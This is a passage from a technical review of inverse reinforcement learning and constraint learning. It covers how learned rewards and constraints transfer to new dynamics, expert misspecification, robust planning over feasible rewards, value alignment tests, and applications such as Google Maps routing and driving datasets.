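A learner can instead include the dynamics in its calculations. Zhang and colleagues, who train on imagined violations, do this with a learned dynamics model. When they knew the form of the constraint, they could recover the position of a wall instead of a stopping distance. They also prove that small changes in the model's parameters shift the recovered constraint roughly in proportion, but the constant of proportionality can be large, and the result does not cover large modelling errors.

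Zhang and colleagues' neural version also targets actual violations, since its ideal selection rule picks only runs that already contain one. But training then raises the average cost over the whole run, which can include safe states from before the violation. In the selected runs, 75% to 100% of the states broke the true constraint, depending on the robot. Zhang and colleagues did not transfer the learned constraints to systems with other dynamics.

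If the learner knows enough about the expert, one observation can reveal an obstacle. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, consider robots that carry furniture together, where only one of them knows about an obstacle. That robot's safety filter makes the smallest change to its planned action that satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1})\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(s_t),\qquad h(s)=\|s-\theta\|^2-r^2.$$

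In this formula, $\theta$ is the centre of the obstacle, $r$ is the safety radius, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the robot may approach. The other robot knows the plan and sees how the filter changes it. The direction of the change gives the direction of the obstacle, and the distance can be worked out because the two sides of the inequality are equal whenever the filter has to intervene. For a round obstacle, exactly one position fits. The other robot could then use that position with a different body and different dynamics.

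This requires the observer to know the other robot's dynamics, its planned action, the form of its filter and the values of $r$ and $\gamma$. No observer could know all of this about a human driver.

### An ant's constraint on other robots

In 2021, Anwar and colleagues reported that a learned constraint transferred successfully to other robots. The constraint, learned from a simulated four-legged ant, was to go no more than 3 units behind the starting line. They reused it on an ant with two disabled legs and on a point robot that had to circle the origin anticlockwise at a distance of 10 units, training a new policy for each robot under the constraint.

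On both robots, the new policies performed as well as an expert, averaged over five runs. Anwar and colleagues also tested constraints learned by a plain classifier and by the baseline that adds a learned penalty to the reward. Both constraints evidently forbade too much, because robots using them never broke the rule but collected less reward than a robot trained without a constraint, even though that robot's runs ended as soon as it broke the rule.

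The choice of inputs helps explain why the constraint worked for the point robot. The ant's state has 113 numbers, most of which don't apply to a point robot, so Anwar and colleagues learned a separate constraint for this test from the ant's position alone. Such a constraint can't forbid moving too fast to stop. It can forbid a position only if the expert never goes there at any speed, and an expert that sometimes approaches the line slowly will visit positions right up to it. The learned constraint is therefore close to the failure set. Similarly, if a learner recorded only distances, its data would show both the car and the truck sometimes creeping up to the wall, and it would forbid only the wall itself.

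The new robot then has to learn its own stopping distance while training its new policy. A position-only constraint would be useless for checking safety from moment to moment, because it gives no warning before the robot crosses the boundary. It also can't represent rules about speed, such as a speed limit.

Qadri and colleagues likewise suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. The convex method's intersection tests used a short list of features, such as closeness to other cars, which probably helped it in the same way when the surrounding drivers changed. None of these experiments included a robot that needs much more room to stop than the one used for the demonstrations.

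### Separating the task from the rule

A learned constraint can also fail to transfer because part of the old task is mixed into it. Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, try to separate the two without knowing the task's reward in advance. Their method works in three steps:

1. It learns a total reward $r$ from the demonstrations by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning.
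2. It looks for the task reward $r_p$ whose policy is most similar to the policy for $r$. The task reward may use only features that the designer has chosen, such as the distance to the goal.
3. It treats the remainder, $r_c=r-r_p$, as the constraint. In a new environment, the robot maximises a new task reward while keeping the cost $-r_c$ at or below the highest value in any demonstrated step.

In the main test, a simulated robot carried an object on a tray without letting it tilt by more than 15 degrees. The learner saw 32 demonstrations with a bar-shaped object. The tests covered 6,000 situations with three kinds of object, and half of the situations used random starts and goals. New objects change the dynamics because they tip over differently. In two other tasks, a robot had to keep a set distance from a wall or press firmly enough on a surface while wiping it. Each task was tested on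 100 new curves.

The method broke the rules less often than all five alternatives in every new environment. It succeeded in up to 89.1% of the tray tests, and its largest advantage over Anwar and colleagues' method, the next best, was 72%. Two of the alternatives did worst throughout because they forbade too much. The other three did reasonably well with the original object when the starts and goals resembled those in the demonstrations, but much worse with new objects. One possible reason is that, in a check on 100 simple reaching problems, the constraints the other methods learned were strongly correlated with the true task reward, while the remainder $r_c$ was almost uncorrelated with it.

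Jang and colleagues also used a real robot arm. After 16 demonstrations with a bar, the arm carried a T-shaped object without tilting it far. In another trial, it followed a new curved wall while pushing a ball. They give no violation rates for these trials.

The separation between task reward and constraint depends on which features the designer chooses for the task. In the tray task, the task reward could use only the positions of the tray and the goal, so anything about tilt had to go into the remainder. If the designer had included tilt among the task features, the method might have counted the tilt rule as part of the task and dropped it when the task changed. The remainder also comes from a reward learned in one environment, so any potential-based shaping in that reward can end up in the constraint, and Jang and colleagues' method has no step for removing it.

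### Rules about order and time

Some rules can't be written as a cost on the current state. If a robot must avoid blue areas until it has visited a green one, the same blue area is forbidden early in the run and allowed later. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) learns these rules as formulas in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

They adapt Kim and colleagues' game between a constraint and a policy. A genetic algorithm searches for the constraint by starting with many simple formulas, swapping and altering their parts, and tuning their numbers. A formula scores well if it rejects many runs from earlier policies, but it scores nothing if it rejects any demonstration. Long formulas lose points. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that earns a high reward under the best formula. To make this possible, the method adds a memory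 to the state, such as whether the robot has visited green, and spreads the penalty for breaking the constraint evenly over the steps of the run.

In the navigation tasks, the new environments had a workspace 1.5 times as large as in the demonstrations, and the coloured areas had new sizes and positions. In another task, a gripper pushed a peg into a shallow hole. The demonstrations used holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, and the tests used tilts of 45 and 90 degrees in either direction. Positions were measured relative to the hole, so the rule could stay the same while gravity pulled the peg in a different direction.

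The table gives one learned formula for each task. To test the formula separately from the policy, Cho and colleagues took 1,000 runs that satisfied the learned formula and counted how many violated the true one.

| True rule | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|
| Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Visit red, green and blue in that order | 18.5% |
| Press on the surface only between two marked points | 0% |
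| Keep the peg against the hole once it tilts, and against the gripper until it is in | 11.2% |

For the rule about red, blue and green, the learned formula had a slightly different structure but almost the same meaning. It required a distance of 0.205 from red areas and 0.267 from blue ones, compared with true values of 0.2 and 0.25.

Policies trained on the learned formulas broke the true rules much more often. In the new peg environments, 63.3% of runs contained a violation, although most violations were small. A single bad step counts against the whole run, and the training method allows some violations in exchange for reward. The gap between 63.3% and 11.2% suggests that finding a policy that obeys the rule was a bigger problem than finding the rule. The five alternative methods, none of which learns explicit temporal rules, had violation rates above 85.9% in every new environment, except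 that one method kept violations low in the wiping task, where its robot often got stuck at the start.

A real robot arm then used a rule learned in simulation to insert the peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees. For each hole, it needed about four hours of practice to find a policy that worked under the rule.

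## How can a system act safely when the learned reward may be wrong?

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from an expert's behaviour using an assumption about how the expert chooses actions. If that assumption is false, demonstrations from several environments can increase the learner's confidence in a wrong reward.

Suppose the expert who carries plates works in a third home, where 5% of rug crossings end in a fall, but she believes the rate is 3%. Her true penalty for a broken plate is 50 points, so she expects 8 − 1.5 = 6.5 points from the rug and 6 from the hall, and she crosses the rug. A learner that knows the real rate, and assumes she does too, infers that her penalty is below 40. In the slippery home, where she knows the rate is 10%, she takes the hall, which implies a penalty above 20. Together, the two homes give a range of 20 to 40, which is much narrower than the first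 home's "below 200" but excludes the true value of 50.

### How people depart from the model

Besides false beliefs, errors can come from how people discount the future. Most methods assume that people discount by a fixed factor per step, but Skalse and Abate point to a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. A common version divides the value of a reward $t$ days away by $1+kt$. With $k=1$, a person prefers 10 points today to 15 tomorrow, which are worth only 7.5 today. But the same person prefers 15 points in eleven days to 10 points in ten days, because these are worth 1.25 and 0.91 today. No fixed discount factor fits both choices, since the first requires a factor below 2/3 and the second a factor above it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* studies what behaviour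 can reveal about the rewards of such people.

People are also often sensitive to risk, while the standard models account only for averages. Other mistakes are unrelated to the task. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The entropy-regularised model treats mistakes as random, so the learner infers a preference when a person repeats the same mistake.

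According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues (2021) found in experiments that a wrong model of a person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that making the model more accurate reduces those errors. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model from data and ran into serious practical difficulties.

### Which errors are harmless?

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine whether a nearly correct model of the expert guarantees a nearly correct reward. They measure error in the reward with the distance from their work on transfer, which compares how two rewards rank policies and is about 0.5 for unrelated rewards.

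*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed that assuming the wrong temperature does no harm by this measure when the learner infers the whole reward. If the learner assumes twice the real temperature, it infers a reward twice as large, which ranks policies in the same way. A learner that already knows the reward and is looking for constraints cannot rescale that reward, so overestimating the noise produced false prohibitions in the three-route example.

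A wrong discount factor can do a lot of harm. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.99 is indifferent between 10 points now and a prize 100 steps away. The prize is worth about 27 points, but a learner that assumes 0.98 infers about 75. In a new environment, the prize is one step away and the alternative is 50 points now. The learner chooses the prize and ends up about 23 points worse off. If the original delay had been 10 steps, the learner would have overestimated the prize by only 11%, so the error matters most for long-term goals.

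Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed discount factor, however small, can leave the learned reward as far from the true one as an unrelated reward would be, unless actions have no effect on the environment. The worst cases come from large shaping terms, which cancel at the assumed discount factor but not at the expert's. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities, except that the worst cases come from redistributing reward among successor states.

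Small errors in the observed behaviour can be just as damaging. A reward that barely distinguishes between actions leads to almost random choices, and so does the same reward with its sign reversed. A tiny change in the observed frequencies can therefore make the learner infer the opposite of what the expert wants.

Like the results on transfer, these theorems describe the worst case over all possible rewards. They might not apply to a learner that considers a smaller set of rewards, as long as that set still includes the true one. But nothing in the examples with the prize and the plates is unusual, and ruling out extreme rewards would not fix the problem in either.

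### Telling preferences from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a learner cannot correct for an expert's mistakes by inferring them together with the reward from behaviour alone, even if it knows exactly what the expert would do in every situation. They describe the expert as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the expert's biases. The learner observes only the resulting policy, $\pi=p(R)$. Any reward fits any policy, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce that policy.

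Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three very simple explanations fit everybody:

- The person has no preferences, and the planner always produces the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they actually do, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
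- The person gets a reward of −1 for doing whatever they actually do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A short program can construct each of these from the policy, so they are about as simple as any explanation can be. A realistic explanation must also specify which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, which probably makes it longer. Worse, every realistic explanation has a counterpart of almost the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get as little of it as possible.

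Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the temperature in the noisy expert's formula leaves every choice probability unchanged under all dynamics. The rank test can identify a reward only because the learner assumes the temperature is positive.

The argument has weak points. The simplicity result depends on the programming language, although it holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann support the claim that realistic explanations are longer only informally, for example by noting that cultures disagree about what is rational. The mirror-image explanation is also easy to exclude, since few would dispute that people at least try to get what they want.

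Partial irrationality is harder to deal with. A patient who keeps missing doses may dislike the side effects or may forget. The records can look the same in both cases, but a reminder would help only the forgetful patient.

Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One early attempt starts with a model of a nearly rational planner and adapts it to the person's systematic errors.

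Evidence other than behaviour can also help identify the reward. In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds cards that only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she is ahead because of the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he is ahead because he seems confident. These two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could inspect Alice's decision procedure could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, but doing this with a human brain requires knowing what its internal signals represent. The observer could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but this would reveal which reward she has only if she plays sensibly towards her goal.

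### Learning from experts who all fall short

It may be easier to put a limit on how much an expert's mistakes worsen its performance than to describe those mistakes exactly. Two of the transfer guarantees use such a limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound grows in proportion to the modelling error, and Villin and colleagues' bound contains a term proportional to the expert's own loss.

These guarantees are consistent with the theorems of Skalse and Abate, in which a tiny error can cause complete failure, because the two measure loss differently. The guarantees limit the size of the rewards and measure the loss in points of reward, with constants that can be very large. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores the size of the rewards, so reversing a very weak preference counts as a complete failure even if it loses almost no reward.

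In May 2026, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, built a learning method on limits of this kind. The designer declares, for each demonstrator $k$, the largest amount $\epsilon_k$ by which that person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward $r$ for which

$$\max_{\pi}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;-\;\sum_{s,a}\rho_k(s,a)\,r(s,a)\;\le\;\epsilon_k\quad\text{for every }k,$$

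where $\rho_k$ is the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Setting every $\epsilon_k$ to zero gives the ordinary feasible reward set. The conditions are linear, so standard software can search the set.

The same calculation corrects the learner's error in the example with the mistaken expert. She loses 0.5 points under her true reward by crossing the rug in the third home. If the learner allows for a loss of up to 1 point in each home, it infers from her choices that the penalty is between 10 and 60, which includes the true value of 50. If it allows for only 0.2 points, it infers that the penalty is at most 44, which again excludes the true value.

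Each additional demonstrator can only shrink the set. One of the paper's guarantees applies when some mixture of the demonstrators comes close to optimal behaviour. Another doesn't require good demonstrators, but every badly wrong reward must be ruled out by some demonstrator's data. This happens when the demonstrator's declared limit is very close to its true loss, so that its apparent loss under the wrong reward exceeds the limit. Very generous limits are safe but give the learner little information.

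The main experiment used a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and planned as if the others did not exist. The error measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short under the learned reward. It dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. A version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning barely improved, from 0.564 to 0.550, because it fitted its reward to the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who were all far from optimal.

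In a second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to score answers that used five arithmetic tools. Each of up to five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. The model scored the correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. The maximum entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

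The designer has to know the limits, but that information may not exist. If it doesn't, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest tuning the limits like any other setting, but then the true reward is no longer guaranteed to stay in the set. Their demonstrators also all acted in the same environment, and the experiments did not test the learned rewards under new dynamics.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

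A learner that has narrowed the reward down to a range still has to choose what to do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al.) offers an answer for rewards that a person has written by hand. The robot assumes that the designer chose a reward that produces good behaviour in the environments they had in mind, and treats that reward as evidence about the true one.

Suppose rewards are weighted sums of features, with true weights $w$ and written weights $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature totals that result from following the written reward in the training environment. The probability of the true weights is then

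$$P(w\,|\,\tilde w)\;\propto\;\frac{e^{\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

The numerator is large if the resulting behaviour is good under $w$. The term $Z(w)$ sums this quantity over all the rewards the designer could have written, and $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good one.

In the paper's main example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target and prefers it to travel on dirt paths instead of grass. The training maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks about it, and the lava weight in the written reward is not evidence of what the designer wants. Every behaviour on these maps has a lava total of zero, so changing the lava weight in $w$ affects neither the formula's numerator nor $Z(w)$. The robot learns about dirt and grass from the written reward but stays just as uncertain about lava as it was before.

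Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target is worth 20 points and each dirt cell subtracts 1. The written reward happens to give lava the same penalty as dirt, but the robot considers two possibilities: a lava cell subtracts either 1 point or 20. On a new map, the direct route crosses four dirt cells and two lava cells, while the detour crosses ten dirt cells.

| | Lava costs 1 | Lava costs 20 |
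|---|---|---|
| Direct route | 14 | −24 |
| Detour | 10 | 10 |

A robot that follows the written reward literally takes the direct route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample possible true rewards and choose the plan with the best result under the least favourable sample. Here, that plan is the detour. If lava is harmless, the detour earns 4 points less than the direct route. In their simulations, this method helped robots avoid lava that they would have crossed if they had followed the written reward literally.

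Planning for the average reward would be less cautious. If the robot assigned only a 5% probability to lava carrying a 20-point penalty, the direct route would be worth 12.1 points on average, and the robot would take it. Worst-case planning also requires the candidate rewards to share a reference point, such as zero for standing still. Otherwise, subtracting a large constant from one candidate would make it the worst case for every plan, even though the constant doesn't change which plan is best under that candidate.

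### Choosing between rewards that fit equally well

Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same gaps as written ones. Most methods nevertheless pick an arbitrary reward that fits and plan as though it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, replace this with a robust rule. For each possible decision $x$, they find the feasible reward under which $x$ would lose the most, and then they choose the decision for which this loss is smallest:

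$$\min_x\;\max_{r\,\in\,\mathcal R}\;L(r,x).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible reward set, and $L(r,x)$ is the loss from decision $x$ if $r$ is the true reward. The value of this expression is a certificate, because the real loss cannot exceed it if the true reward is in the set. If the certificate is too large, the designer knows the data are insufficient for this use.

The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates how much better one policy is than another. It can use experts from different environments, as long as there is a known limit on each expert's mistakes. It finds the smallest and largest differences that any feasible reward allows, then reports the midpoint. In a small driving example with six pieces of feedback, the difference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm's estimate was 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. An estimate based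 on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64.

In the companion paper *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) choose the policy with the smallest average loss over the candidate rewards. Returns are linear in the reward, so this is the same as planning with the average of those rewards, their centroid.

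The three rules can disagree. Suppose the plate-carrying robot has narrowed the penalty to between 10 and 60 points. It moves to a home where one in ten rug crossings ends in a fall, but the hall route takes six minutes. The hall route is then worth 4 points, and the rug route is worth 8 points minus a tenth of the penalty.

| Rule | Choice | Penalty 10 | Penalty 50 (true) | Penalty 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
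| Best worst-case reward | Always the hall | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Smallest worst-case loss | Rug on 60% of trips | 5.8 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Best average reward | Always the rug | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The last rule treats every penalty in the range as equally likely. The robust rule mixes the two routes because always taking the hall could lose 3 points compared with the best choice, and always taking the rug could lose 2. With the mixture, the robot never loses more than 1.2. The robust rule may be poorly suited to safety, though, because it counts three wasted minutes as just as bad as three points of broken plates.

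### What the average reward turns out to be

In the table, the robot knew everything about the reward except the size of one penalty. Lazzati and Metelli don't assume such knowledge, so the result depends on how the average weights the candidate rewards. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive. They correct this by limiting the values that the rewards produce instead of the rewards themselves, which gives every relevant policy in the original environment the same weight.

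For an optimal expert who never randomises, the average is then 1 for the actions the expert took and 0 for the alternatives in the same states. For an entropy-regularised expert, it is $\log\pi_E(a|s)$, up to scale. The learner can estimate both from recordings without knowing the dynamics. If an optimal expert visits 20 states, each with at least 10% probability per recording, about 60 recordings are enough to find the average exactly with 95% confidence.

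A policy that is optimal for this average is also optimal for the true reward in the original environment. This guarantee doesn't extend to a new environment, where both of these rewards again lead to little more than copying the expert. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every arrow key in a small simulated grid world, the resulting policy favoured the expert's key presses, which would be wrong if the expert cared about the destination. Averaging over every reward that fits the demonstrations therefore doesn't replace knowledge about what kind of reward is plausible.

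### The price of caution

The worst case depends on which rewards the designer considers possible. If the range of penalties extended to 1,000 points, the rule that maximises the worst-case reward would keep the robot off the rug even in the first home, where only one crossing in a hundred ends in a fall. Lazzati and Metelli point out that with no limit on the size of rewards, the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy, so the robust rule cannot be used to choose between policies. They also note that the robust choice is hard to compute for general planning problems.

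A robot that treats everything new as possible lava may be safe but useless, since it might refuse to cross a new carpet. It also needs a safe fallback. Stopping, for example, is usually safe before an intersection but not on a motorway.

A robot can lose less by gathering more information than by staying cautious permanently. Suppose the expert takes the hall in a home like the one in the table. If we allow for a mistake of up to 1 point, this demonstration raises the lowest possible penalty from 10 to 30. The hall then becomes the best choice on average, and the robust rule's worst-case loss falls from 1.2 to about 0.67. A cautious robot can use such calculations to decide when to ask for another demonstration.

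None of these rules protects the system if its model of the expert rules out how the expert actually behaves. In the third home, a learner that assumes the expert makes no mistakes would plan cautiously for penalties between 20 and 40, but its certificate would guarantee nothing if the expert's penalty were 50.

### Testing a reward in several environments

A designer can also test a learned reward before relying on it. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) look for the shortest test that shows whether an agent's values match a person's. They call an agent aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, from every starting state, its policy's expected return under the person's reward is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible.

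When rewards are weighted sums of known features, each choice between a best action and a worse one sets a linear condition on the agent's weights. Many of these conditions follow from the others, so the test can leave them out. In the plate example, a robot passes in the first home if its penalty is below 200 and in the slippery home if it is above 20. Testing in both homes therefore catches a robot with a penalty of 5, which would pass a test in the first home alone. But a robot with a penalty of 25 passes both tests and still chooses the rug in the third home, where the person's true reward favours the hall.

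Brown and colleagues prove that two carefully designed environments can be enough to check whether a rational agent is aligned under all dynamics on the same set of states. Amin and Singh's gambles show how this can work when the reward depends only on the state. Suppose a state should be worth 0.6, where the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. In one environment, the agent can stay in that state or take a gamble with a 59% chance of the best state and a 41% chance of the worst, and an aligned agent stays. In the other, the chance of the best state is 61%, and an aligned agent gambles. If the agent chooses correctly in every state of both environments, each of its rewards is within 0.01 of the person's. With a discount factor of 0.9, it can then lose at most 0.2 points of return, out of a possible 10, in any new environment with the same states.

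Checking a reward takes far fewer environments than learning one because the tester already knows the right answers. For a person who cannot write the reward down, Brown and colleagues also consider tests based on the person's preferences between behaviours. The two-environment test also assumes that the agent plans perfectly and that the tester can set the dynamics at will. It covers only the states in its environments, so if neither environment contains lava, an agent can pass with any reward for crossing lava.

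## How far have these methods been taken beyond simulated test environments?

Nearly all experiments so far have used grid worlds or simulators, where researchers had already defined the states, actions and dynamics. Real behaviour is recorded as GPS traces, video or text, which researchers must turn into a decision problem before a learner can infer rewards or constraints. The largest attempts to go beyond simulators have been in route planning, driving and language models.

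### Turning recordings into actions

Cohen's short proposal *IRL in General Environments* points to two assumptions that fail outside the laboratory. Typical algorithms assume a Markov decision process with a finite number of states. They also assume they are given a record of the person's actions and a list of the available alternatives, often without specifying how to obtain either from raw observations.

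Much of the theory is hard to apply without a list of states. The rank test requires a complete table of the dynamics, and Cao and colleagues' formula requires the frequency of each action in each state. A person in an ordinary home is rarely in exactly the same state twice, so the learner has to make assumptions about which situations are alike.

Mislabelled actions can distort the reward directly. A camera might record a plate hitting the floor on one rug crossing in a hundred. If the software treats this as an accident, it belongs to the dynamics. If the software treats "drop the plate" as something the expert chose, the noisy-expert model at temperature 1 implies that dropping a plate is only about 4.6 points worse than holding on to it, when the true penalty is 50. In the slippery home, where one crossing in ten ends in a fall, the same mistake gives a penalty of 2.2. A second environment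 doesn't correct the error, although the disagreement between the two homes would be a warning. A wrong list of alternatives can cause a similar error. If a box blocks the rug and the learner doesn't know it, the expert seems to dislike the rug.

In the discussion of the proposal, a researcher from CHAI, a research centre associated with Stuart Russell, said that experienced people there did not regard inverse reinforcement learning as nearly complete. The researcher also objected to Cohen's testing ideas on an idealised agent, arguing that real systems will look nothing like one. Cohen answered that any competent agent has to approximate ideal reasoning, so we should expect it to fail in the same ways. The labelling problem affects simple learners too, so it remains whoever is right.

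These methods have gone furthest beyond simulation in areas where actions are unusually easy to identify. For example, a driver at a junction takes one of a few roads, and a language model picks one token from a fixed vocabulary.

### Route planning in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned route preferences on a road map with 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. They used a statistical model to match GPS readings to the map, which solves Cohen's labelling problem for this one kind of behaviour. After removing trips with loops, poor GPS data or unusual length, they had 110 million routes for training and 10 million for validation, split by date within a two-week period.

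Every destination is a separate task with the same reward. The system calculates each road segment's reward once and stores it. A fast search then finds the best route between any two points. A learned policy would need different instructions at each junction for each destination, which is far too much to store or compute.

The comparison system used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Barnes and colleagues report that it predicted the driver's exact route on 42.8% of trips worldwide, and that the learned reward raised this to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and scooters, which they could test only in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24.1%.

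Results from the test cities show where the improvement for cars came from. One component is a neural network that calculates a road segment's reward from features such as travel time, speed limit and road type. The other is a separate adjustable number for every segment on the map.

| Reward | Exact route predicted |
|---|---|
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Neural network | 46.3% |
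| A number for each segment | 49.3% |
| Both | 50.3% |

The network alone achieved a little under half of the full gain. The rest depends on numbers attached to individual roads, which don't help with roads outside the training data. Some of these numbers correct map errors. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and training offset the error by giving that segment a large bonus. The bonus doesn't reflect drivers' preferences, so if somebody corrected the map, the model could rate the road too highly until it was retrained.

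The system covers many road networks by dividing the world into regions and learning a reward for each. When Barnes and colleagues applied one region's reward in another, accuracy fell, and they concluded that a reward learned in a small area would work badly worldwide. They attribute the drop to local preferences, but it could also be because the same road type or speed limit describes quite different roads in Cairo and Syracuse. The rewards therefore transferred successfully only to later trips and other destinations on familiar roads.

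Their model of the driver is a compromise between noisy and perfect planning. Let $v_0(s)$ be the reward of the best route from $s$ to the destination. The algorithm then repeats

$$v_h(s)=\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s,a)+v_{h-1}(s')}$$

for $H$ steps, where $s'$ is the segment that action $a$ leads to. With $H=10$, the modelled driver chooses noisily for the next ten segments and takes the best route after that. This trained 70% faster than the fully noisy model of Ziebart and colleagues, but it predicted only 0.2 percentage points more routes correctly.

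The fully noisy model can also break down on a network with loops. Suppose every junction offers three roads, each with a penalty of 1 point. Each extra step then multiplies the combined weight of all possible routes by $3e^{-1}\approx1.10$, so endless detours outweigh direct routes and the modelled driver never arrives. With a penalty of 1.2 points per road, the factor is 0.90 and the problem disappears.

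Another weakness is that all the demonstrations come from trips with navigation switched on, so many drivers were presumably following the app's directions. Their routes partly reflect what the old system recommended.

### Constraints from recorded traffic

Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, inferred a constraint from HighD, a set of vehicle recordings from German motorways. Like the method of Anwar and colleagues, theirs assumes a known reward and alternates between updating the policy and the cost. It chooses each new cost $c$ by solving

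$$\max_c\;\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\;J(\pi,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi_E,c)\le\beta,$$

where $J(\pi,c)$ is the average discounted cost of policy $\pi$, $\beta$ is the limit and $\Pi$ contains the policies found so far. This makes even the cheapest of those policies as expensive as possible while keeping the expert within the limit. The practical version replaces the minimum with a weighted average over the policies, which is easier to compute but loses the proof of convergence.

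The learned cost depended on the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle in front. Nobody knows the true rule that the drivers followed, so Gaurav and colleagues checked how often each method gave high costs to combinations of speed and distance found in the expert data. Their method did so less often than two alternatives, but a constraint that forbade nothing would have passed this check perfectly. Four small synthetic problems with known constraints provide better evidence of accuracy. On these, the method's mean squared error was 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.31 for the alternatives. The motorway check used the same kind of traffic as the training data, so it did not test transfer to a new road type or task.

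*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a driving benchmark built from the same recordings. The car may not exceed 40 m/s or come within 20 metres of another vehicle. The benchmark's designers chose these limits, and the demonstrations come from simulated agents trained to obey them. The human drivers only supply the surrounding traffic, so the benchmark tests whether a learner can recover a known rule, not whether it can discover the rules people follow.

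Geng, Li and colleagues (*DRIVE*, 2025) learned a constraint from recordings of an urban intersection and tested it without retraining on roundabouts and motorways. Their model gives each change of state a cost $\phi(s,s')\ge0$ and a probability proportional to $e^{-\phi(s,s')}$. A planner then looks for a route that keeps $\phi$ below 0.05 and follows hand-written rules, including a minimum distance of 10 metres from the vehicle in front.

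| Recording | Learned rule broken | Collision rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Intersection, used for training | 0% | 1.2% |
| Second intersection recording | 0.08% | 3.3% |
| Roundabouts | 0% | 4.7% |
| Motorway | 0% | 4.6% |

Geng and colleagues present the violation rates of zero as evidence that the constraint transfers, but these rates only measure whether the planner obeyed its own learned rule. If the rule were too permissive on a roundabout, the violation rate would still be zero. A cost of zero everywhere, which would forbid nothing, would even maximise their training objective as printed, because the objective treats the term that normalises the probabilities as a constant. Their pictures of the learned constraint do show forbidden areas, so the actual training evidently did more than the formula requires.

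The collision figures are more informative because the collision rule doesn't depend on what the system learned. Most of the increase in collisions appeared on the second intersection recording, before the type of road changed. This suggests that the increase came mainly from the system fitting its training recording too closely, and less from the change to roundabouts and motorways.

### Medicine, sport and moving limits

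Liu and colleagues list further applications of constraint inference, most of them still proposals. In medicine, a learner could infer from doctors' decisions which doses are excessive and which changes in dose are too abrupt. In professional sport, it could infer the limits players respect, although it would have to account for teammates and opponents.

The survey's main criticism is that researchers mostly test these methods in simulators and have hardly studied how learned constraints generalise to real-world control. There have been trials on real robots, such as peg insertion under a learned temporal rule, but they cover a narrow range of situations. The survey also notes that an existing robust method allows for changes in dynamics between training and deployment but not for changes in the reward, which matter most when a constraint must work across several tasks.

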